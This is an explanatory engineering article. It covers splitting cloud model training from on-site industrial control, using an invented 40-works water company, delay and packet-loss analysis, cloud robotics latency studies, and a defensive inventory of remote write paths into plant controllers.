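# Keeping AI control on site: separating cloud training from safety-critical control loops

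## The parts of the system and what passes between them

For many AI systems that act on physical equipment, engineers train the model in the cloud and run it on site. The cloud consists of remote, shared computers reached over a network that the plant does not control. The on-site computers, also called the edge, are installed in the plant, vehicle or machine itself. Measurements travel from the site to the cloud, and trained models travel back. The equipment should keep working when the link fails.

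The equipment on the site side is operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. NIST, the US standards agency, counts industrial control, building automation and transport systems as OT in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Unlike a typical fault in office computing, an OT fault can cause physical damage, such as a pipe bursting because a command reached a valve too late.

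### A water company with 40 treatment works

Take a water company with 40 treatment works. The company and all its numbers are invented. Each works has four automatic functions:

- Surge protection guards the pipes against the pressure wave that follows when a pump stops or a valve shuts suddenly. It must act within 100 milliseconds.
- Pump pressure control corrects the pressure in the outgoing main about once a second.
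- Chlorine dosing relies on a learned controller, one whose behaviour comes from a trained model and not from hand-written rules. It makes one decision every five minutes.
- A pumping schedule, recalculated every hour, settles which pumps run and when, largely to use cheap electricity.

The slowest of these four has 36,000 times as long to act as the fastest, so the answer to whether the cloud can do the job is unlikely to be the same for all of them.

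The company has a close counterpart in K-water, a South Korean public water corporation, which completed a pilot of AI operation at its Hwaseong plant in April 2022, according to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, counts 43 plants in the programme. The plants' models determine valve openings, chlorine doses and doses of coagulant (a chemical that makes dirt clump together) every one to five minutes. Operators working from laboratory tests previously needed more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change in the water. Estimates of the benefit differ. Shin attributes a 4% cut in chemical use to an early project at Hwaseong, while Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, gives 14%.

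### Loops, controllers and safety systems

A control loop is the repeated cycle of measuring a process, computing a correction and acting on it. At the water company, a gauge reads the pressure in the main, and a controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the target value it tries to hold. If the setpoint is 4.0 bar and the gauge shows 3.8, the error is 0.2 bar and the controller speeds the pump up a little. A second later it repeats the comparison. Many industrial loops compute the correction with a formula known as PID control, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

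correction = P × (error now) + I × (error accumulated so far) + D × (rate at which the error is changing)

The first term responds to the present gap, the second removes a small gap that persists, and the third damps the swing past the target. An engineer picks the constants P, I and D for each loop, and no training is involved.

Loops often nest, with one loop supplying the setpoint of another. Every five minutes, the learned chlorine controller produces a target dose, and a plain loop beneath it holds the dosing pump to that target. The pumping schedule likewise sets targets for the pressure loop. NIST gives cycle times for such loops from milliseconds to minutes.

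A simple loop usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs a stored program and sets its outputs. The program can include PID formulas, timers, counters and logic such as "if the tank is full, close the inlet".

A safety system is separate equipment whose only task is to bring the process to a safe state when the process exceeds its limits. A safe state is one in which the process harms nobody, such as stopped, vented or held. The safety system has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, so that a fault in the ordinary controller does not disable it. The water company builds its surge protection this way. According to NIST, engineers traditionally kept safety systems physically apart from the control network, but some modern products combine the two so that they can exchange information. The word "separate"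 in a brochure may refer only to the logic, so anyone assessing a plant has to check which kind it has.

### The Purdue levels

Engineers sort all these parts into the levels of the Purdue model, a hierarchy that Theodore Williams and a team at Purdue University published in 1992. The uses of AI in the table below follow joint guidance led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cyber security agencies. The guidance treats levels 4 and 5 as one.

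| Level | What belongs there | At the water company | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, pumps | Pressure gauge, chlorine analyser, dosing pump | Source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers such as PLCs | Pressure loop, dosing loop, surge protection | Small pre-trained models |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, operator screens | Control-room screens, learned chlorine controller | Early signs of equipment trouble |
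| 3 | Site-wide supervision and records | Pumping schedule, historian (the database of past readings) | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Planning, billing, model training | Language models, analysis of exported data |

Mustard argues in *Excerpt #2*, part of a series adapted from the book *Industrial Cybersecurity Case Studies and Best Practices*, that the levels of the hierarchy classify functions, not places. This is a reply to some engineers who consider the hierarchy obsolete now that sensors can report straight to the cloud. If a company moves its inventory program to the cloud, the program stays at the same level. The levels differ in time scale because lower functions must respond sooner and plan less far ahead.

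Mustard also draws a rule of dependence from the hierarchy, and this rule is the most useful part for cloud-trained control. The plant must be able to run without level 4, then without level 3, then without level 2. If level 1 fails, the plant must either operate safely or shut down. A plant that stops dosing when the cloud is unavailable breaks this rule, even if its model is good.

Advice differs on links that skip levels. Mustard sees no objection in principle to a sensor at level 0 reporting directly to a program at level 3, provided that engineers secure the link. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Mustard is describing what the functional model permits and NIST what a network should permit by default. But a designer who adds a cellular sensor to a pump still has to choose which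 advice to follow.

### Why train in the cloud and run on site

Training a model means going through a whole set of examples many times and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. Running the model means feeding in the latest readings and calculating one output in a single pass for each decision, with the weights held fixed.

Hartmann, Stranghöner and Neumann (2025) report the computing needed to train and run a neural controller for a magnetic levitation machine, a carrier that floats on magnets above a factory surface. They trained the network on 4.6 hours of recordings, about 66 million control steps, within two days on one graphics processor. The trained network then ran on a single core of an industrial PC and had to deliver new coil currents every 250 microseconds. The slowest of a million runs took 242 microseconds. A wider network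 needed up to 478 microseconds and would have missed the deadline. Running the controller on site therefore takes little computing power, but the local processor limits the model's size.

Slower loops leave far more time for computation, and small models need very little hardware. The drone controller in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) fits into 50 kilobytes of working memory on the drone's own board and computes its output in about 93 microseconds. The networks in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) occupy between 536 bytes and 7.5 kilobytes of storage on a microcontroller. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, reports that ordinary processors take milliseconds per output and specially configured chips take microseconds or less. Any of these could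 easily keep up with a chlorine decision every five minutes. Large language models are the exception because they need big computers even to run. The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC places them mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they work on data exported from the plant.

Computing power is also a weaker reason to train in the cloud than people tend to assume. Hartmann and colleagues used only one graphics card. K-water mostly uses modest models such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, and Shin reports that each model draws on one to three years of data. Three years of readings taken once a minute come to about 1.6 million rows, which an office computer can handle. Computing power is a stronger reason to use the cloud for large image models, or for controllers trained in millions of simulated runs.

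The better argument for cloud training is that it can pool data from many sites. K-water sorts raw water into ten types and keeps separate models for conditions such as heavy rain, high turbidity (cloudiness) and excessive algae. A single treatment works may have a severe algal bloom only once in several years, so a model trained on data from forty works will have many more examples of such rare conditions than one trained on a single site's data.

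The evidence is mixed on how well such lessons transfer between sites. *Advancing multi-site emission control* (2026) took relationships learned at one waste incinerator and tested them at others. The transferred model accounted for between 61% and 84% of the variation in a combined index of carbon and pollutants, depending on the plant. Carbon monoxide and sulphur dioxide were more sensitive to local conditions, including each plant's reagent dosing and setpoints. The study predicted emissions but did not control anything, so it supports pooling only indirectly. It does suggest that the water company should expect to train one shared model and then adjust it for each works, which means testing and tracking up to 40 versions.

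Ali, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) divide the work in much the same way in *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, a review of research on cloud-assisted control from 2012 to 2026. They assign model learning and fleet coordination to the cloud, and fast feedback and fallback to the site.

### Data out, models in, commands in

Ali and colleagues also write the controller as an equation that shows where outside influence can enter. With the time steps and security terms left out, it is

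*u* = *K*(*x̂*, *r*, *θ*)

Here *u* is the action, such as a pump speed, and *K* is the controller's rule for choosing it. The term *x̂* is an estimate of the current state of the process, based on measurements. The setpoint is *r*, and *θ* is the set of controller parameters, which in a learned controller are the model's weights.

Data out is the set of measurements each works sends to the cloud: flows, pressures, water temperature, turbidity, chlorine readings and past doses. Sending this data changes nothing at the site by itself, but CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers can use a central store of operational data to plan more precise damage.

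"Models in" is the flow that replaces *θ*. It carries a model package, the set of files delivered to a site: weights, settings, version, test record and signature. Suppose the water company issues a new chlorine model every 90 days. No site needs it the same day, so there is time to test it first. Once installed, however, it sets the chlorine dose 288 times a day at each works, which is slightly more than a million doses over 90 days at 40 works.

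The "commands in" flow changes *r*, or sets *u* directly, while the process is running. If the company calculated its pumping schedule in the cloud, where it can see electricity prices and demand across the region, it would send 24 schedules a day to each works, 960 in all. A bad schedule would do damage for at most an hour before the next one replaced it. But staff would have little time to examine each schedule before it took effect, and the connection would have to be open nearly all the time. Engineers disagree about whether a plant should accept such commands at all.

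Industrial diagrams often show only two of these flows. The Industry IoT Consortium's architecture, which NIST reproduces, has data flows, which carry data up from the equipment, and control flows, which carry commands down to it. A model package fits neither description well, because it crosses the network as a file, like data, but then determines what the equipment does for months. A reviewer who asks only whether the cloud can send commands may truthfully be told that it can't, even if every chlorine dose at the plant depends on a file from the cloud.

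### Two meanings of "one-way"

The same gap makes the phrase "one-way" treacherous, because it can describe two designs that point in opposite directions.

"One-way" can describe either a physical barrier or how a model is deployed. The physical barrier is a data diode, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. When it faces outward, measurements leave the site and nothing returns through it. In one-way deployment, the cloud trains a model, the site receives it, and the cloud takes no part in the decisions that follow. This can be a sound design, but it is still a path into the site, because the model comes from outside and changes how the equipment behaves.

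Siemens' *AI Suite on Industrial Edge*, the manufacturer's description of a commercial product, shows data leaving the factory and models entering it. Images from an inspection line go out to a store where data scientists retrain the model. A management program at the factory then fetches the packaged model and distributes it to devices beside the machines, which run it without needing the cloud. Because the factory starts the transfer, a firewall may well log it as an outgoing connection, even though the model is entering the factory.

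The water company therefore needs more than an outward data diode. Its chlorine models need a second route into the plant, which could be another diode facing inward, an intermediate machine that checks each package, or a technician with a disk. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend pushing data out of the plant without giving AI systems *persistent* access into it, which rules out a permanently open inbound connection but leaves room for occasional model deliveries.

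The company could permanently close the way in by training each works' model on its own premises, and the levitation experiment suggests that the computing would be affordable. But it would lose the pooled data, which was the best reason for using the cloud. If it wants the shared model, it can at most narrow the way in to one kind of file that arrives a few times a year and goes only to the chlorine controller, with no route from there to the surge protection.

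## Deciding which functions must run on site: delay and lost messages

The water company could run its models in the cloud as well as train them there. Each works would send its readings to the cloud and receive pump speeds and chlorine doses over the same network. The network is too slow for only some control loops, though many engineers reject this arrangement because they consider it too slow for control in general. A short calculation can identify the loops that need a faster response.

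The delay that matters is the time between a change in the process and the equipment's response. For a cloud controller, Ali and colleagues count the time spent sensing, sending the data up, waiting in a queue, computing, sending the answer down and moving the valve or motor. An on-site controller has most of these delays too, so the cloud's disadvantage is only the extra delay, and a fast cloud computer can offset some of that.

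### How much delay a loop tolerates

Suppose the pressure in the main swings gently up and down. A controller that responds promptly speeds up the pump while the pressure is low. If its correction arrives half a cycle late, the pump speeds up while the pressure is high, and each correction makes the swing bigger.

Control engineers use two numbers, the crossover frequency and the phase margin, to describe how close a loop is to that point. Both describe a wave that travels once around the loop, from the pressure reading to the pump and back to the pressure. Slow waves come back larger, but fast waves come back smaller because a pump and a long pipe cannot follow rapid changes. At the crossover frequency, the wave comes back the same size. The phase margin is the additional lag, expressed as an angle, that the loop could take at this frequency before the wave came back half a cycle late.

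A delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ω × τ radians to a wave of frequency ω. The loop reaches its limit when this added lag uses up the whole phase margin at crossover:

tolerable extra delay = phase margin (in radians) ÷ crossover frequency (in radians per second)

Suppose a slow loop and a fast loop both have a phase margin of 60 degrees, or about 1.05 radians. If the slow loop's crossover frequency is 1 radian per second, or one cycle in about six seconds, it tolerates 1.05 ÷ 1 = 1.05 seconds of extra delay. If the fast loop's is 50 radians per second, or about eight cycles per second, it tolerates 1.05 ÷ 50 = 0.021 seconds, or 21 milliseconds. An extra 50 milliseconds from the cloud would use about 5% of the slow loop's allowance but would be more than twice what the fast loop tolerates.

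At the calculated limit the loop oscillates without settling, so a working loop needs a shorter delay. Keeping 45 of the 60 degrees of margin allows only a quarter of the calculated delay, about 0.26 seconds in the slow loop and 5 milliseconds in the fast one. The formula also assumes a steady delay and a process that responds roughly in proportion to its inputs.

An engineer can partly choose how much delay the loop tolerates. Making the controller gentler lowers the crossover frequency, and halving that frequency roughly doubles the tolerable delay, but the loop then takes longer to correct a disturbance. That may not matter when controlling a reservoir's level, but a machine that balances something can't respond much more slowly.

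### Why the slowest replies matter more than the median

Network delay varies from message to message. People usually quote the median, but a controller also depends on the slower half of the messages. A pressure loop that runs once a second makes 86,400 corrections a day. If one reply in a thousand is badly late, the loop gets about 86 such replies a day, even if the median delay is excellent.

Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026), in *Offload or Overload*, tested a small wheeled robot that had to turn a corner and avoid an obstacle missing from its map. They ran the task twenty times on each of several computers. With the larger onboard computers, the robot always avoided the obstacle, but with the smallest it succeeded only 70% of the time. The average time to update the map was about the same on all of them, but the slowest updates on the smallest computer took up to half a second. Moving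 a model on site therefore does not by itself prevent slow replies, since these delays occurred on board, without a network.

Engineers can make a varying delay constant by holding every reply until a fixed time after its request. The controller can then allow for a known delay, but that delay has to be long enough for nearly all replies to arrive. If most replies take 20 milliseconds and a few take 80, the loop has to run as if every reply took 80. The controller has to treat any later reply as lost, because it arrives too late for the decision it was meant for.

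### How many messages a controller can lose

In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004), Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues worked out how many measurements a controller can lose before it can no longer track the state of its process. They studied the Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the state from a model and corrects the prediction whenever a measurement arrives.

The simplest case has one variable. At each step the process multiplies its present value by a number *a* and adds a random disturbance. If *a* is larger than 1, the process runs away when left alone, like a pole balanced on its end. Each lost measurement then multiplies the expected squared error of the estimate by *a*² and adds a little more for the new disturbance. If measurements arrive with probability λ, this growth happens with probability 1 − λ, and the average squared error stays finite only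 if (1 − λ) × *a*² is less than 1. Rearranged, that gives

critical arrival rate = 1 − 1/*a*²

For *a* = 1.25, the critical arrival rate is 0.36, so the filter can lose almost two thirds of its measurements. When Sinopoli and colleagues simulated this process, the estimation error grew dramatically at an arrival rate of 0.3 but stayed under control at 0.4.

For a process with several variables, *a* is the growth factor of its fastest-growing part, and the formula gives only a lower bound, so the true critical rate may be higher. Below the bound, the average squared error grows without limit for at least some starting conditions. The bound is exact in some cases, such as when only one part of the process is unstable. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, later calculated the exact value for a much wider class of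 systems.

*Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the threshold also depends on how one measures the error. If the average absolute error, rather than the average squared error, has to stay finite, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*a*, or 0.20 in the example. A finite average can still be far too large for the equipment, so neither threshold is a safe operating limit.

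Most processes at a treatment works do not run away in this sense. Chlorine decays on its own, so its *a* is below 1 and the uncertainty levels off even if no measurement arrives. A tank level has an *a* of about 1, so its uncertainty grows only slowly. Random losses are therefore much less dangerous to the water company than to the operator of a machine that has to balance.

The 2004 result assumes that each message is lost independently of the others, so it does not cover outages. When a digger cuts a cable, every message fails until someone repairs the cable. A link that is down for one hour in every thousand has an arrival rate of 99.9%, far above the critical 36%. But if the process takes one step a second with *a* = 1.25, the error grows about 87-fold in the first 20 seconds of the outage and about 650,000-fold in the first minute.

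*Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2012), which shares its main title with the earlier paper, repeats the analysis for a channel that switches between good and bad spells. With one variable, if a loss follows another loss with probability *q*, the average squared error stays finite only if *q* × *a*² is less than 1. For *a* = 1.25, *q* must be below 0.64, so runs of losses must average fewer than about 2.8 messages, however rare the runs are. A network supplier's monthly availability figure does not show how long individual outages last, so the water company would have to ask, and plan separately for the long ones.

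### The case for the cloud: emergency braking

Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, make the most direct argument against keeping fast decisions on site. They argue that a powerful remote computer can more than make up for the network delay. They tested this on emergency braking, a task few engineers would consider giving to the cloud.

The experiments ran in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car, truck or motorbike travelled at 20, 40 or 60 miles per hour towards a stationary obstacle about 300 metres ahead. A front camera took 10 frames a second. An object detector examined each frame, and the vehicle braked after the detector had found the obstacle consistently over several frames. The detector ran either on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough to fit in a vehicle, or on a server with a large graphics processor. The brake controller always stayed in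 the vehicle.

Sharma and colleagues required an answer within 100 milliseconds, the time between two frames. The server could run the largest detector in the family within this limit, but the Jetson could not, so they used a medium-sized one there.

| | On the vehicle | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Medium | Extra large |
| Computing time | 95 ms | 29 ms |
| Median network round trip | None | 22 ms |
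| Total in the median case | 95 ms | 51 ms |
| Total with a slow network (55 to 65 ms) | 95 ms | 84 to 94 ms |

In the median case, the server setup detected the obstacle almost 20 metres earlier than the Jetson did, and the vehicles stopped farther away. With the Jetson, vehicles often stopped near or inside the unsafe zone at 40 and 60 miles per hour. The server's computing time rose only modestly when other programs ran on it too, while the Jetson's jumped to between 100 and 150 milliseconds under even a light extra load.

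The failures came mainly with trucks. With the slow network, a truck at high speed braked too late. With the rarest delays, those of the slowest 1% and beyond, trucks became unsafe at 40 miles per hour as well. Sharma and colleagues' own formula for the time available helps to explain why:

time available = distance to obstacle ÷ speed − speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 60 miles per hour, or 26.8 metres per second, when an obstacle comes into view 75 metres ahead. To stop in time, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared must detect the obstacle and react within 0.88 seconds, while a truck that brakes at 5 has 0.11 seconds. (The distance and both braking figures are invented.) An extra 40 milliseconds of delay would use about 5% of the car's time and more than a third of the truck's.

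The server returns results 44 milliseconds sooner, but this accounts for very little of the 20-metre gain, because a vehicle at 60 miles per hour travels only about 1.2 metres in that time. Most of the rest must come from the larger detector, which recognises the obstacle from farther away. The Jetson could also have run that detector, at 126 milliseconds per frame. That is too slow for 10 frames a second, which allows 100 milliseconds per frame, but fast enough for seven. The lower frame rate would probably have reduced the gain by a few metres, but the vehicle would have kept most of the benefit without any network.

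Sharma and colleagues report that the server's braking points came close to the Jetson's on the slow network. This is also hard to reconcile with a 20-metre lead, because the additional 33 to 43 milliseconds amount to only about one metre of travel at 60 miles per hour.

Their theoretical argument separately overestimates how long frames wait to be processed. To allow for waiting, they replace each computing time τ by τ ÷ (1 − *F* × τ), where *F* is the number of frames per second. At 10 frames a second, this turns the Jetson's 95 milliseconds into 0.095 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 1.9 seconds, and the server's 29 into 41 milliseconds. The cloud would then be faster even with a network delay of more than 1.8 seconds. But the formula assumes that frames arrive at random and take a random time to process. A camera delivers a frame exactly every 100 milliseconds, and a computer that needs 95 has always finished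 before the next one arrives, so no frame has to wait. The cloud is therefore faster only if the network adds less than 95 − 29 = 66 milliseconds. Sharma and colleagues defend the queue term by pointing out that an overheated processor may slow down, which is a real risk but calls for a model of overheating. The error does not affect the braking results, which come from the simulator.

A bigger gap is that the tests did not run the control loop through a public cloud. Sharma and colleagues measured network delays to an Amazon data centre, then added them to the link between the simulator and a dedicated server. They avoided the public cloud because its response times change with the time of day and other customers' load, but a real vehicle relying on the cloud would have to cope with that variation. They also did not model outages. The study is good evidence that distance alone does not make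 a remote computer slower than a local one, but it does not justify making a vehicle depend on the remote one.

*Supercomputing for High-speed Avoidance and Reactive Planning in Robots* (2025) supports the narrower point about speed with a physical experiment. A robot dodged projectiles while a computing cluster about 300 kilometres away planned its movements. The network round trip averaged 16 milliseconds, and the robot avoided 88% of the valid shots. The round trip to another cluster, about 4,000 kilometres away, took 57 milliseconds. Light in a glass fibre needs about 40 milliseconds for that round trip, so better equipment could remove at most about 17 milliseconds of the delay.

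### Robots that use a model on another computer

The case for using the cloud is strongest when the model is too big for the machine's own computer. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, often have billions of parameters. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculated the delay for one such model with 2.7 billion parameters. A current onboard computer takes about 53 milliseconds per answer. A data-centre processor takes 28 milliseconds over 5G, including the network delay. Over 4G the total is 73 milliseconds, or 273 if the cloud is distant. These are best-case calculations, and real software tested on one processor reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed.

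Measurements on real robots also show that an on-site computer can take longer to run a model than a cloud processor. Pohland and colleagues had two robot arms pass a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box. The model took 60 milliseconds per answer on a cloud processor, 144 on a large onboard computer and 440 on a smaller one. The arms succeeded 80% of the time with the cloud processor or the large onboard computer, and 30% of the time with the smaller one. In a separate test with a nearby server, a small random network delay, averaging 10 milliseconds each way, reduced success from 80% to 70%. A faster server brought it back to 80%. Each of these ten-point changes is a difference of two runs in twenty, so the results of this second test are suggestive at best.

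How much a delay hurts depends on how far objects move during it. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this mostly in simulation, with 200 attempts for each setting. In one task, a robot had to put a bowl within 3 centimetres of the centre of a plate moving at 10 centimetres a second. A delay of 100 milliseconds, during which the plate moves 1 centimetre, cut success from 71.5% to 40.5%. Picking up a moving bowl required less precision, and the same delay cut success only from 86.5% to 74%. With almost stationary objects, even a 200-millisecond delay lowered success by only a few percentage points.

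They also compared four places to run the model, using the bowl-and-plate task at 7.5 centimetres a second:

| Where the model runs | Delay | Success |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot | 73 ms | 84.5% |
| Nearby server over Wi-Fi | 38 ms | 95.0% |
| Shared server over 5G | 43 ms | 82.0% |
| Distant cloud | 218 ms | 41.5% |

The shared server responded almost as quickly as the nearby one but performed worse because it sent each robot at most five responses a second, a limit that delay measurements alone would not have shown.

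Robot engineers often compensate for the delay by having the model send several future actions at once. The robot carries out the first few while the model computes the next batch. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) presents a method for joining the batches smoothly. The model produces 50 actions at a time, enough for one second. When it starts a new batch, it keeps the actions from the previous batch that the robot will have carried out by the time the new one arrives, and generates the rest to continue from them. The program bases the number of actions to keep on the longest recent delay, since a batch that arrives late would leave a gap.

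Black and colleagues tested this method on real robot arms that lit candles, folded shirts and plugged in cables. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay did not reduce its speed or accuracy. Robots that paused for each answer became steadily slower as the delay grew. Two other methods, which averaged overlapping batches, shook the arms so violently that they triggered the protective stop.

Sending actions ahead keeps the robot moving, but it does not make the robot react sooner. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives an example. If an answer takes 100 milliseconds and the robot performs one action every 20, the first action is based on an image that is 100 milliseconds old, the next on one that is 120 milliseconds old, then 140. The robot performs 50 actions a second, but none of these actions takes account of anything that happened after the image was taken. According to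 *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026), a longer batch covers a longer network delay but also gives errors in the model's predictions more time to build up. Shirts and cables mostly stay where they are, which helps to explain why Black and colleagues saw no loss.

Bansal, He and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving*, ran ten real arms from a single remote processor in this way. They found it practical with network delays of up to about 50 milliseconds, and the buffered actions absorbed even large variations in delay. Old actions reduced performance far more when arms picked moving bricks off a turntable than when they sorted stationary bricks.

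If a robot can stop, waiting is much safer than acting on old information. *Homeward* (2026), a study of robots whose cameras have shifted, tested both with a quarter-second delay. When the robots stood still during the delay, the success rate of the study's corrected models changed by between −3.7 and +1.2 percentage points. When the robots kept moving and used old images, the same models lost 38 to 70 points, and models without the correction lost 15 to 48. A plan based on an old image makes the robot repeat movements it has already made, an error that Black and colleagues' method is designed to avoid. A water treatment works cannot pause while it waits for an answer, because the water keeps flowing.

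Other designs keep a quick controller on the robot and use the cloud only for slower judgements. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a cloud model sends a description of the task to a small network on the robot, which combines it with the current camera image. With one second of added network delay, a real arm still succeeded in 80% of trials with stationary objects and 70% with moving ones. A comparison system that used prediction to compensate for the delay failed every trial. Each condition had only ten trials, but much larger simulated tests showed the same pattern.

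Jiang and colleagues consider such a split unattractive because the intermediate data can take 258 milliseconds to reach the robot over 5G. Their calculation assumes that the robot waits for this data. Peng and colleagues' robot continues with the latest data it has received, so the delay is less of a problem for their design.

In *VLA Handover* (2026), a small model on the robot performs the tasks and a server takes over only when software predicts a failure. Raising the delay from 0.1 to 1 second lengthened the average task by less than 1.2 seconds, compared with 3.6 to 5 seconds when the server did everything. But the handover system's success rate was 4 to 11 percentage points lower in one set of tasks.

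### Placing the water company's four functions

The delay formula can be adapted to a controller that works in regular steps. Suppose the company's engineers choose 20 readings per cycle at the crossover frequency and a phase margin of 60 degrees. Since 60 degrees is a sixth of a full cycle, the loop tolerates a sixth of 20 readings, or about 3.3 steps, of extra delay. If they want to keep 45 degrees of that margin, it tolerates only about 0.8 of a step. The pumping schedule is not a fast feedback loop and can go out a few minutes early. The results below depend on these invented design choices.

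| Function | Time scale | Tolerable extra delay | Does delay rule out the cloud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge protection | Must act within 100 ms | About 40 ms | Yes |
| Pump pressure control | Every second | 3.3 s at the limit, 0.8 s with margin | No |
| Chlorine dosing | Every five minutes | 17 min at the limit, 4 min with margin | No |
| Pumping schedule | Every hour | Several minutes | No |

Surge protection has to run on site. If reading the gauge and starting the valve take 60 of the 100 milliseconds available, 40 remain. The 22-millisecond median that Sharma and colleagues measured would fit, with a little time left for computing, but their slow cases of 55 to 65 milliseconds would not. A surge gives the controller only one chance, so a single slow response matters even if the average is good. Pumps often stop suddenly because of a power cut, which can also disable the network equipment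 just when the protection has to act.

The company should keep the pump-pressure loop on its local controller because of the risk of outages. In a one-minute outage, the pump would miss 60 corrections and hold its last speed while customers open and close their taps. Delay would not be a problem, since a reply within half a second is quick enough and most networks manage that easily. But the loop needs only a few lines of arithmetic, which the local controller can do, so moving it to the cloud would add the outage risk without any benefit.

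Chlorine dosing could tolerate a delay of minutes, but running its small model on site lets the works keep adjusting the dose through a long outage. The pumping schedule is the best candidate for the cloud because it depends on regional prices and demand. This matches the time scales that Ali and colleagues describe, which range from milliseconds for stabilisation to minutes for optimisation. An hourly schedule can tolerate cloud delays, so the company has to decide on other grounds whether a live process should accept targets from the cloud.

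## Finding every path by which the cloud can change the site

Many security engineers object to cloud control even when delay is not a problem, because any connection that can deliver a legitimate change to a plant can also deliver one from an intruder who has stolen a password or taken over a supplier's server. For example, a pumping schedule from the cloud would reach the works in time, but an intruder could send a false one over the same connection. Every new connection adds to the plant's attack surface, which is the set of points where an intruder could try to get in.

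For cloud-trained control, the most important part of the attack surface is the write paths, which are any routes by which something outside the site can change what the site's control equipment does. If no write path leads from the cloud to a controller, an intruder who takes over the whole cloud account can read the plant's data but can't use the account to move a valve. A company can rely on this only if its list of write paths is complete, because an intruder could use any path it missed.

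Complete lists of connected devices are rare. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes a US government watchdog's review of 22 civilian agencies. Only seven had fully met a requirement, due in September 2024, to list their networked OT and other connected devices. Listing the paths to those devices is harder than listing the devices themselves.

### Seven kinds of write path

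Engineers can start at each controller, with the equation *u* = *K*(*x̂*, *r*, *θ*), and ask who outside the works can change each term. This can reveal paths that a network diagram misses because nobody remembered to draw them. The setpoint *r* and the weights *θ* are the obvious terms to check, but a software update can also change the rule *K*. The estimate *x̂* is easy to overlook. For example, if a turbidity sensor sends its readings to its maker's cloud and the works fetches them from there, anyone who can alter the readings in that cloud can change the chlorine dose without touching the controller.

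| Write path | What it can change | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct setpoint writes | Targets such as pressure or dose | List every account and program that may write each setpoint, then compare the list with the log of actual changes |
| Remote administration | Almost anything, including the control program | List support accounts and remote desktops, and try to reach each controller from outside |
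| Configuration sync | Alarm limits, user accounts, firewall rules | Change a harmless setting in the central console and see which sites pick it up |
| Software and model updates | The controller's rule or weights | Find out who can start an update, who signs it and whether the device checks the signature |
| Licence or feature switches | Whether the equipment runs at all | Read the contract, and keep a spare unit offline past its next licence check |
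| Vendor modems | Whatever the attached device can reach | Open the cabinets, and match SIM cards against phone bills and suppliers' parts lists |
| Outbound connections | Depends on which replies the device obeys | Record the traffic leaving the site, and ask the supplier what can come back |

Direct setpoint writes and remote administration are usually quick to find because somebody set them up on purpose. Old accounts take longer because they don't appear in the log until somebody uses them. Engineers also have to identify every machine that could reach a controller, not just those approved for support. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with CISA and other US agencies, describes intruders who ran the manufacturers' own programming software on rented computers and connected to exposed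 controllers.

Some controllers have a physical switch that can close part of this path. According to the FBI's public warning *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the "run" position blocks unauthorised changes to logic, configuration and firmware (the device's built-in software). Staff should move the switch only for an update, so that nobody can reprogram the controller unless someone is at the works. The site still needs a list of who may send setpoints, because a running controller normally has to accept new ones.

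Configuration sync is harder to recognise as control. A central console that keeps alarm limits the same at all 40 works never sends a command to a pump, but those limits determine when staff learn that something is wrong. The FBI reports that in some of the US attacks, intruders disabled alarm and shutdown logic in the controllers themselves, so that equipment could enter an unsafe condition without warning to the operators. Someone in control of the water company's console could silence alarms at every works with one change.

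### What a supplier can reach

Suppliers often keep an update path for good reasons, but the buyer may not know which systems it reaches. In 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses, one from the Chinese maker Yutong and one from the Dutch maker VDL, underground and away from outside radio signals. Ruter reported that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network for software updates and diagnostics, including the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air.

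The Yutong connection was a remote write path from the supplier, the same kind that a cloud update service uses. The test showed what the maker could do, but nobody stopped a bus in service. This is the most useful public case for a buyer because Ruter examined the equipment instead of relying on the supplier's description. The water company could do the same with one pump controller on a workbench before it buys 40.

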